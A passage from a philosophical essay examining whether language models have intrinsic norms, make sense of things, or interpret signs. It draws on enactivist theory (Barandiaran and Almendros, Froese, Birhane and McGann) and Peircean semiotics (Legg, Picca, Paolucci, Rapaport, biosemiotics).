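It matters more whether biologists should speak of purposes and values at all. *Living systems* points out that such language is usually inappropriate for natural phenomena, and asks whether living things are an exception. *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (2024) argues that enactivists must rely on phenomenology to count the simplest organisms as cognitive. Jonas had similarly said that only a living being can know life. But if we recognise a bacterium's needs only because we have needs ourselves, the diagram of arrows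 does not establish that the bacterium has them. Someone could accept every arrow and still ask why sugar is good *for* the cell, and not just one of the causes that keep it going.

### Norms from outside

Developers also have a standard of better and worse for a language model. During training, they usually measure the error in a single prediction as

loss = −ln P(actual next token)

A language model's loss is about 0.11 if it gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.61 if it gave that token a probability of only 0.01. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call this standard completely extrinsic to the model's operations. The network does not need a low loss to keep running, whereas a bacterium that does badly enough at maintaining itself disintegrates.

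A model does nothing to keep itself in existence, and its file of weights can sit unused on a disk for years without changing. Developers do delete models that perform badly, but people decide what counts as bad.

The enactive standard also differs from the one in function-based theories of content, because it depends on a system's present organisation rather than on a history of selection or learning. A trained model has such a history, whereas Davidson's Swampman does not. The enactive standard reverses the results, since Swampman breathes and digests, so water is good for him from his first moment, but nothing is good or bad for the model.

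### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros give three conditions for being an autonomous agent, and compare a bacterium with a language model on each.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces or sustains itself | Its metabolism builds the cell and its membrane | People build and maintain it |
| Normativity: its norms come from what it needs to survive | Nutrients are good for it and poisons are bad | Its norms come from a training objective |
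| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does | It regulates its own contact with its surroundings by swimming | It reacts to prompts, though tools and planning make it less passive |

To explain the last condition, they describe a nurse caring for a patient. The nurse's actions are good for the patient by the patient's own norms, but the patient does not perform them.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks", rather than an agent. An automaton carries out operations without supervision but does not set its own ends. A person who summarises a report performs an action, while a chatbot that does so carries out an operation, though both can be called tasks. The chatbot's output still has the structure of purposeful writing, because people wrote its training text for their own purposes, and later training keeps the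 output within bounds that people can interpret. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the chatbot's intentionality is derived twice over when it borrows from that text, and a third time when its written reasoning shapes what it produces next.

They think the user supplies part of the conversation. People can imagine a conversation with an absent friend by supplying both sides. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, so the experience of conversation is genuine, but there is no agent on the other side. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, gives language models a larger role, calling them "linguistic enactors" that take part in human sense-making through language, though not through a body.

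Some of the evidence for the automaton view is weak. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but coding agents now run tests and correct their own work. Their claim that a model does not produce or maintain itself is harder to dispute. However, they allow that an individual need not be a metabolism. A person's habits can support one another and form an identity with norms of its own, as when someone tries to write well because they think of themselves as a philosopher. They would deny that a chatbot's character could be a network of habits like this, because the model's conversations don't change its weights. That reason would not apply to a system that kept learning from its own conversations, if its habits came to depend on what it did.

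### Language as something people do

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply the enactive view to language. They argue that people who credit models with mastering language assume that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing, whose essential features a model could capture, and that data can capture all of it. On the enactive view, language is a way of acting, which many enactivists call "languaging", so no model could capture it completely.

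Birhane and McGann say that languaging has three features that models lack.

- **Embodiment.** When Ann's brother says "It's fine" about a broken cup, his tone, his pause and the way he turns to the sink are part of what he is doing. A transcript leaves out most of this.
- **Participation.** People make sense of things together, and neither of them fully controls the result. Two people who meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, although both want to get past. Conversations can develop in a similar way.
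- **Precariousness.** A conversation can go wrong at a cost to the people in it. If Ann takes "It's fine" at face value, she may hurt her brother or lose some of his trust.

They conclude that current designs are probably incompatible with these features in principle.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that he knows nobody who thinks models are complete in either sense. If so, Birhane and McGann have misdescribed their opponents, but their own account of language could still be right. A more serious difficulty is that people can get to know each other through letters alone, without tone, gesture or shared timing. The letter-writers do have bodies, and the exchange can go well or badly for them. These stakes therefore separate them from a chatbot more than the physical form of the exchange does.

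### Froese's dilemma

If language is so closely tied to living, it is surprising that chatbots are good at it. Tom Froese, himself an enactivist, raises this problem in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. The following three claims cannot all be true.

- Linguistic competence like that of today's language models requires sense-making.
- Sense-making requires a living body.
- Language models have this competence and no living body.

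Froese takes the third claim as established, and so must accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that such competence never required sense-making.

He sets out the choice in response to *The Blind Spot* (2024), by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. They argue that scientists overlook lived experience, although all scientific theories depend on it. Shortly before the book came out, Frank wrote in Big Think that talk of chatbots "hallucinating" is an example, because it describes statistical errors as if they were a subject's experiences. In the book's chapter on cognition, the three argue that no AI system comes close to "realizing relevance", which means having things show up as relevant to it.

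Froese has two objections to enactivists who deny that language models make sense of anything. First, their position got much of its force from the failures of earlier AI, and language models have now in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. Second, their position threatens their own central claim that human cognition is inseparable from lived experience, which is harder to maintain if a system can speak this well without making sense of anything. Froese therefore accepts that language models are sense-makers of a new, non-biological kind, with a distinctive, technological body. He hopes this will help enactivists work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

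This is a change of mind since *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, in which Durt, Froese and Fuchs explained fluent text by the patterns that people's lives leave in language. An orthodox enactivist can still give that explanation, and say that a chatbot's competence required sense-making by the people who wrote its training text, not by the chatbot. People may speak out of lived experience even if a machine can produce similar sentences in another way, so *The Blind Spot* need not undermine itself.

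Gahrn-Andersen's *Human languaging and large language models* (2026) gives a more direct answer. It describes an approach on which only self-producing, living systems can engage in languaging, and a language model is a machine that people made. But nobody disputes that models are not alive. If languaging is by definition something that living things do, Froese can grant that models don't do it and still ask how they manage to converse.

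Froese is right that enactivists can no longer support their view by pointing to what machines fail to do. But the success of language models shows only that one of the two claims about sense-making is false, not which one, so it does not favour his choice over the alternative. To show that a model makes sense of things, he would need to say what identity it maintains and what would count as things going badly for it, and the model's competence alone does not answer either question.

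### Robots, simulations and life support

Consider a robot that drives to a charging point whenever its battery runs low. Moving allows it to charge, charging supplies current, and current keeps it moving:

moving → charging → current → moving

If nobody else charges the robot, each of these processes will stop without the others. The robot therefore seems to satisfy Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of autonomy. It also seems to be adaptive, because it acts before its battery is flat.

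Enactivists usually deny that such robots are autonomous. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, wrote that AI systems do not constitute their own identity, and that researchers project one onto them. The robot's body is a single thing because a factory assembled it, and it remains one when the battery is dead. But Thompson and Stapleton hold that autonomy, not the chemical production of a body, is what matters for cognition, and they count the nervous system as a candidate autonomous system. Enactivists must then either accept that the robot makes sense of its surroundings in a very minimal way, or add a condition about how it comes to have a body. Froese described robots that regulate their own internal states as a first step towards more organism-like systems.

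Matthew Egbert and colleagues built computer models of bacteria whose swimming depends on a simulated metabolism. The models reproduced much of what real bacteria do, such as ignoring food when it is plentiful. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river is not a river. A simulated membrane "decays" because a program lowers a number, and the computer keeps running the program after the simulated cell has died, so nothing that actually sustains the process is at risk.

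A functionalist can answer that an observer who interfered with the simulation would find the same pattern of dependence as in a real cell, so if that pattern is what matters, the simulation has it. Di Paolo and Thompson reply that precariousness is an unavoidable feature of matter that no functional description fully captures. This repeats Searle's dispute with the functionalists, but about life instead of understanding. Enactivists specify more definitely than Searle what a program leaves out, but they still have to show that thinking needs it.

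Suppose that Ann is in hospital, and machines do the work of her lungs and kidneys. Her blood would get oxygen whether or not her own muscles worked, so by the strict definition that process is no longer precarious. Her thoughts about her brother clearly still have meaning. Di Paolo and Thompson can agree, because they allow autonomous systems to incorporate artificial parts, and most processes in Ann's body still depend on the rest of it.

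But if doctors gradually replaced every process that could fail, until Ann was in no danger of dying whatever she did, she would presumably still miss her brother. An enactivist can say that her identity as a person, made up of habits and relationships, remains precarious even if her body is safe. That is plausible, but it means that the needs of a living body no longer sustain meaning in her case. It also makes it harder to rule out a machine with that kind of identity.

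### Whether precariousness explains content

Suppose Ann stays at home because she wrongly believes it is raining, and so avoids a fatal accident. Her belief helped her survive, but it was still false. A true belief can also lead someone into danger. Survival alone therefore cannot supply correctness conditions for beliefs.

The same gap appears in the bacterium. If it follows a rising concentration of sugar into a poison, the cell is harmed, but it did not register the sugar wrongly. Its need for food also does not settle whether its state is about sucrose, sugars in general or anything it can digest. Beliefs about prime numbers have even less to do with an organism's needs.

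Enactivists can accept much of this. Di Paolo and Thompson say that basic cognition establishes what is relevant and does not represent states of affairs, and that abstract problem-solving presupposes basic cognition. This may be true of every thinker so far, since all of them have been alive, but it does not follow that only living things could have states with content. Enactivists also need to explain how creatures for whom things matter came to have beliefs that can be false. If they appeal to shared practices such as language, they must show why only a precarious being could take part.

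One could instead combine the enactive view with a function-based theory. A history of selection or learning would explain what a state is about, and precariousness would explain why anything matters to the system. A language model might then be wrong about the rain even though rain is neither good nor bad for it. The enactive view would have most to say about understanding a person or a situation. Perhaps only someone who can be cold and wet fully grasps why Ann's brother prefers to stay in when it rains, but working out that he prefers to stay in may require much less.

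## Signs and their interpreters in semiotics

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on signs from the 1860s until shortly before his death in 1914. Semioticians who follow him think a weathercock is a sign of the wind only because it can lead someone or something to take it as one. Ann, for example, sees the church weathercock pointing west, so she expects rain and brings in the washing. These semioticians think an account of the weathercock's meaning is incomplete if it mentions only the metal bird and the wind that turns it. They make the same complaint about any theory that explains meaning as a link between a symbol and the world.

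### Sign, object and interpretant

Peirce held that signification relates a sign, an object and an interpretant. In Ann's case the sign is the weathercock, specifically the direction it points, since its colour makes no difference. The object is the wind's direction. The interpretant is the effect through which the sign comes to stand for its object, here Ann's thought that the wind is in the west. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* describes the interpretant as an understanding of the relation between sign and object, or better, as a translation of the sign into a more developed one.

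In a definition from about 1902, which Marty (1997) includes in a collection of such passages, Peirce insisted that no combination of two-place relations adds up to this three-place one:

*R*(sign, object, interpretant)

Suppose a visitor takes the weathercock for an ornament. The wind turns the bird, the bird catches his eye, and the wind on his face makes him think how windy it is. Wind, bird and visitor are now connected in pairs, but the visitor has not taken the bird as a sign of the wind. To do that, he would have to think about the wind because of the way the bird points. Three separate links are therefore not enough, but a causal theory of meaning could still succeed if it included that "because".

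An interpretant can itself be a sign, as when Ann tells her brother there is a west wind and he shuts a window. In his early work, Peirce thought that every sign must lead to another, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later saw such chains as tending towards an ideal end, at which inquirers would understand the object completely. He therefore distinguished the interpretation someone actually reaches from the one inquirers would settle on after enough inquiry. Someone who hears "I saw her duck under the table" may think of a bird until the answer to a question or two corrects the mistake. On this view, a misinterpretation is an interpretation that further inquiry would overturn.

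### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce also sorted signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon resembles its object, sometimes only in structure, as when longer arrows on a weather map stand for stronger winds. An index has a real connection with its object, often a causal one, as a weathercock has with the wind. A symbol depends on a habit or convention. English speakers habitually take the word "wind" to stand for wind, though the word neither resembles the wind nor moves with it.

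Many signs are of more than one kind, and by 1903 Peirce doubted that anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index. Even a weathercock involves a convention, since a newcomer has to learn that it points to where the wind comes from.

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot about the wind, and it answers, "The wind is from the west." The words are symbols. Whether the answer is also an index depends on how the chatbot produced it. If the model has only its training to go on, it may say "west" because west winds are common where Ann lives, and it would then have said the same in an east wind:

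P("west" | west wind) ≈ P("west" | east wind)

If it looks up the current reading at a weather station, the wind turns an instrument, the instrument changes the reading, and the reading changes the sentence. The first probability is then much higher than the second. Ann cannot tell from the words on her screen which of the two cases she is in.

An index raises the same problem about error as Dretske's definition of information. Peirce's *On the Nature of Signs* (1873) requires a sign to be connected to its object so that it indicates that the object is a certain way when, and only when, the object is that way. If a weathercock rusts and points west in a north wind, it fails this requirement, so it seems to be no sign of the wind's direction, rather than a false one. By 1909 Peirce clearly allowed that a sign can represent its object falsely. To say that the rusted weathercock is wrong, we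 need some fact about what it is supposed to do, or about what further inquiry would show.

### Symbols without indices or icons

Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, uses this classification to argue that language models have captured symbols but lack the other two kinds of sign. She thinks the hand-written AI of earlier decades failed because engineers tried to fix the meanings of symbols in advance, whereas a sign's meaning continues to develop as the sign is used. Google's PageRank method did better by treating each link to a web page as a vote and giving more weight to votes from important pages. It derives an interpretation, the page's importance, that none of the people who made the links had in mind. Language models do something similar with words on a vast scale.

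To show what language models still lack, Legg imagines discovering a bright pink beetle and naming the species. The name is at first an index, tied to the beetle in front of her. Her descriptions of its colour and its mating at dusk are icons drawn from what she perceives. As other people find and study more specimens, these descriptions become general symbols. Logic also constrains what everyone says, since a beetle that is pink all over cannot be green. A language model learns associations between the words people produce in such inquiries. In Legg's view, it has no robust connection with any beetle and too little of the logical structure, which Peirce counted as iconic.

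Her evidence for the missing indices is that ChatGPT confidently gave false answers. OpenAI said in 2022 that one stage of ChatGPT's training had no source of truth. As evidence for the missing icons, she cites exchanges in which ChatGPT told users that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. She also cites a test of propositional logic on which ChatGPT scored 48% and GPT-4 64%. These results come from systems of 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about what models lack now.

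Live data and cameras partly answer the objection about indices. A photograph is an index of a scene because the scene caused it, and an icon because it resembles the scene. Legg wants indices because they can contradict what we say about their objects, and tools can supply such indices. When a coding agent runs a faulty program, the error message is an index of the fault, and the agent uses it to revise the program. But the correction usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake in another session. A chatbot with access to a weather station may also answer without consulting it.

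Even a model without tools may have some access to indices. Peirce counted proper names as indices, and the name "Bristol" in a model's output has a history of use that leads back to the city. Legg could accept this but reply that the connection is too indirect to correct the model's errors.

The claim about icons is harder to maintain. Legg quotes a definition from Peirce on which an icon's parts are related in the same way as the things they represent. In the small network that learned to add on a circle, the angles are related in the same way as the numbers, and the network depends on this to add correctly. Legg means something stricter, a structure that makes a thinker recoil from any contradiction, but people do not always meet that standard either. A proof checker attached to a model rejects every invalid step, but that discipline belongs to the combined system rather than to the model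 alone.

In *Peirce and Generative AI*, a post to a mailing list about Peirce, Richmond (2025) includes an objection to Legg's argument from a reader called Ulysses, who argues that language models are primarily icons because a model is a diagram of language. Legg replied that this was the first response she had received from someone who knew enough about Peirce's semiotics to challenge her argument. But even if Ulysses is right about language, Legg could still be right about the world, because a diagram of how people write about wind need not be a diagram of wind.

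Legg says that today's models do not yet interpret signs fully, which leaves open the possibility that better ones could. She also holds that meaningful concepts require several thinkers connected to one another and to surroundings in which they act and get feedback. Giving a model a camera would meet only part of this requirement.

### Human readers and utterances without a subject

Picca (2025) proposes in *Not Minds, but Signs* that we stop treating language models as minds and study them as machines that produce signs for people to interpret. On this account, a model recombines words without access to objects, and the interpretant arises when someone reads the result in a particular context.

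Picca compares the output to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, which the semiotician Umberto Eco called an "open work" because the score leaves much to the performer. The person who writes the prompt also shapes the result. Someone who asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence as a stand-up comedian would explain it to teenagers chooses a genre and an imagined audience as well as a subject.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) contrasts language models with Dada, the artistic movement whose members tried to break up ordinary meaning by combining words arbitrarily. Readers still find some meaning in Dada texts because they bring habits of interpretation with them. The paper places language models at the opposite extreme, since they produce intelligible text by reviving patterns made familiar by people's past use of signs.

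Picca's approach is useful for studying how prompts and readers affect what a text means. It works less well for Ann's question about the wind. Berio's piece can have many good performances, but "The wind is from the west" is right or wrong however Ann interprets it. Picca likens Peirce's triad to one of prompt, model and reader, which gives the object no separate place. Many outputs also now go to other programs, and no human reads them until much later. Picca suggests setting aside the question of whether models understand, but also answers it by saying that they do not. The fact that readers interpret the output does not establish that answer.

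The Italian semiotician Claudio Paolucci objects to using human meaning as the standard at all. *The Peircean Theory of AI* (Friedman and Thellefsen, 2025) draws on his account of "machinic enunciation", in which a system produces utterances by assembling earlier ones, without any conscious subject behind them. Paolucci thinks people also assemble their utterances from earlier ones. If Ann writes a letter of condolence, most of her phrases come from other letters, and their order and tone follow custom. On his view, the "I" in her letter is an effect of this assembling, not its source.

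Picca thinks the lack of a subject separates models from people, while Paolucci thinks it shows how similar they are. Paolucci is right that an utterance can make sense even if no single mind invented it. But the origin of Ann's phrases does not explain why she is writing today, or why she crosses out one that would hurt her friend. A defender of the subject can accept that she assembles borrowed words and still hold that she chooses among them because of what she wants to say.

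### Whether computers use signs

Some theorists deny that machines interpret signs. Thibault and Allois report Duncker's view that chatbots produce "unsigns", which the machine does not treat as signs. The philosopher James Fetzer had already defended a more general version of this claim by 2001. He distinguished marks that are meaningful for a system from marks that are meaningful only for its users, and held that a computer's symbols are of the second kind, so a computer does not use signs in the sense that people do.

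In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, Rapaport replies that if a semiotic system is one that interprets signs, computers are semiotic systems too. His reply depends on a view he calls internalism, that any thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of external things. When Ann sees the weathercock, light reaches her eyes, and about a tenth of a second later her brain has produced a perception. Her two eyes receive slightly different images of the same weathercock. Rapaport concludes that she works with something her brain has constructed. If interpreting a word means relating it to such an internal representative, a computer can do that too.

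Many philosophers would say instead that Ann sees the weathercock itself, and that the processes in her brain are how she sees it. Even if internalism is true, it puts Ann and the computer in the same position without explaining what makes the internal representative of either stand for the wind. Fetzer can say that computers lack whatever does this, but he then needs to explain what does it in people.

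Rapaport adds that cognition could be computable even if the brain does not compute. An algorithm might produce thinking by a different process, and he holds that anything running it would really think. Searle rejected a similar claim about programs, and the comparison with brains does not settle that dispute.

Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, questions whether symbols could explain thoughts. He criticizes the theory that a person's belief about rain is a relation to a symbol in their head, and that the belief is about rain because the symbol means rain.

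1. Ordinary symbols mean what they do because of people's conventions and intentions.
2. Conventions and intentions already involve thoughts about things.
3. So if the symbol in Ann's head meant rain in the ordinary way, its meaning would depend on thoughts, which are what the theory was meant to explain.
4. If the symbol means rain in some other sense, the theory owes us an account of that sense, and the familiar example of words does not supply one.

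Horst applies the point even to what makes a mark a particular type of symbol. The shape P is one letter in English and a different one in Greek, and only convention determines which it is on a given page.

Function-based theories are attempts to give the account that the fourth step requires, so Horst's argument does not refute them. But if the argument is right, their supporters cannot assume that inner states can have meaning just because words do. Millikan would object at an earlier step, since she explains the meaning of words by their function and not by speakers' intentions. Peirce would also object to separating words from thoughts in this way, because he held that thoughts are themselves signs and need their own interpretants. In his 2011 preface, Horst stands by the criticism but allows that other notions of representation may play a constructive role in the cognitive sciences.

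### Whether an interpretant must be a conscious thought

Phenomenologists hold that lived experience is what makes anything meaningful to anyone. Semioticians disagree about whether meaning requires experience, and Peirce's own statements about consciousness conflict. He wrote in a dictionary entry of 1902 that intelligent consciousness must enter into the series of interpretants, but in a text from about the same year he wrote that consciousness did not seem essential to understanding a sign. In 1908 he defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", but explained that he had added those words as a "sop to Cerberus" because he despaired of making his broader idea understood.

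One of Peirce's examples in Marty's collection is a sunflower. If a sunflower, by turning towards the sun, became able to reproduce another that turned in the same way and had the same power, the first sunflower would represent the sun. In that passage, Peirce reserved the word "sign" for representations with a mental interpretant. He thought these might be the only real cases of representation, but left the question open.

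Peirce's 1887 essay *Logical Machines* discusses devices that William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand had built to draw logical conclusions. Peirce said that they work on a simple principle. To make a machine reason from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", one builds it so that event A causes event B, and B causes C. A will then cause C, although nobody built that connection separately. He wrote that every machine is a reasoning machine in this sense.

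Peirce also saw two built-in weaknesses in machines. A machine has no initiative, because it cannot find its own problems or choose between procedures. It also has a fixed capacity, whereas a person with a pencil and enough paper can always go further. He asked, for example, how a machine could find its way through a geometry proof of 70 or 80 steps. Computers can now find much longer proofs, and a language model can handle tasks that nobody designed it for. Models still mostly work on problems that people set them. Peirce did not consider this a defect, since we want a machine to do our business and not its own.

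Elsewhere Peirce was less generous to machines. The catalogue summary of his *Reasoning and Instinct* reports him as saying that logical machines do not strictly reason, because they cannot criticise themselves or correct defects that arise. Around 1906 he gave the Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns stored on punched cards, as an example of a "quasi-sign", a sign that lacks the full three-place relation.

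Winfried Nöth, a German semiotician who has written about "semiotic machines", takes the idea of a quasi-sign to suggest that interpreting signs is a matter of degree. A machine may meet some of the conditions and fail others. Suppose an AI agent looks after a greenhouse. It reads a wind gauge, writes "strong west wind" in its notes and, because of the note, closes the vents on the west side. Since the note is a further sign of what the reading indicated and guides the agent's action, it looks like an interpretant on Peirce's broader definitions, whether or not the agent is conscious.

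Friedman and Thellefsen defend a view of this kind. They treat the interpretant as a functional effect that links a sign to its object, and count a system's response as an interpretant when it adapts to the context. But they regard the machine's interpretation as incomplete because the machine does not genuinely reflect on its own methods. An agent that tests its work and changes its approach does some of what they ask for. They would have to say how genuine reflection differs from this. If the difference is consciousness, they can no longer treat the interpretant in purely functional terms.

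### Interpretation and life

Biosemioticians study signs throughout the living world, and many of them think that interpretation begins with life. The Danish biologist Jesper Hoffmeyer described cells as interpreting the chemicals they respond to. For a bacterium, a rising concentration of sugar is a sign of food, and swimming on is the sign's interpretant. Hoffmeyer also thought that interpretation comes in degrees. He called the range of interpretation open to a creature its "semiotic freedom", and thought it had tended to increase in evolution.

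The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in the 1990s that symbols are built on indices and indices on icons. A child first connects words with things, and then learns how words relate to one another. A text-only language model seems to start with the relations between words. On this view, what such a model has learned cannot be fully symbolic, however well it writes, so Deacon would reject even Legg's concession that models have captured symbols. One could also take the models as evidence that symbols can be learned another way. In later work Deacon traced interpretation itself to systems that do work to keep themselves in existence.

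Walsh Matthews and Danesi (2019), in *AI*, combine this biological approach with an appeal to lived experience. They draw on Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist who held that each animal's bodily plan determines the kind of world it lives in. A computer's plan is its program, which has no basis in a living body. They conclude that a computer processes information while a human mind interprets it, guided largely by lived experience. The difference in bodies is real, but it could also mean that a machine interprets in its own way. To rule that out, they need to explain why interpretation requires a living body.

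Biosemioticians can answer that a sign matters to an organism that may die if it misreads the sign. This is much the same idea as sense-making in enactive theory, with the organism as the interpreter. The answer explains why the bacterium's response matters to the bacterium, but not why the greenhouse agent's note could not be an interpretant.

### The user in function-based theories

The semiotic complaint about two-place relations is fair against a theory that explains meaning only by what causes a symbol, but much less so against function-based theories, which require that a state carry information and that the system use it. In Millikan's account of the frog, the mechanism that makes the frog snap uses the representation, and what it does plays roughly the role Peirce gave the interpretant.

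| Sign | Object | What the sign leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Weathercock | Direction of the wind | Ann's thought that the wind is in the west |
| Activity in the frog's eye | Food | The frog's snapping |
| Reading in the greenhouse | Wind at the gauge | The note, and then the closing of the vents |

In 1904 Peirce said that, in the broadest sense of "sign", an interpretant need not be a sign, and in 1907 he wrote that some meanings are feelings and others are existing things or facts. These remarks weaken an objection a Peircean might make, that the frog's snapping is not a further sign of food. A function-based theorist can also explain why the frog's state is wrong when it snaps at a pellet, which the three-place relation between sign, object and interpretant does not explain by itself.

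The two approaches still differ over how much an interpreter must be able to do. In a function-based theory, the use that gives a state its content may be completely fixed, as it is in the frog. Peirce was more interested in interpretations that people can question and improve. If the gauge in the greenhouse sticks, an agent that keeps closing the vents is using a representation that has become false. Another agent might notice that the gauge does not match a second one, stop trusting it and reinterpret its earlier notes. This agent does more of what Peirce found missing in the logical machines of his day.
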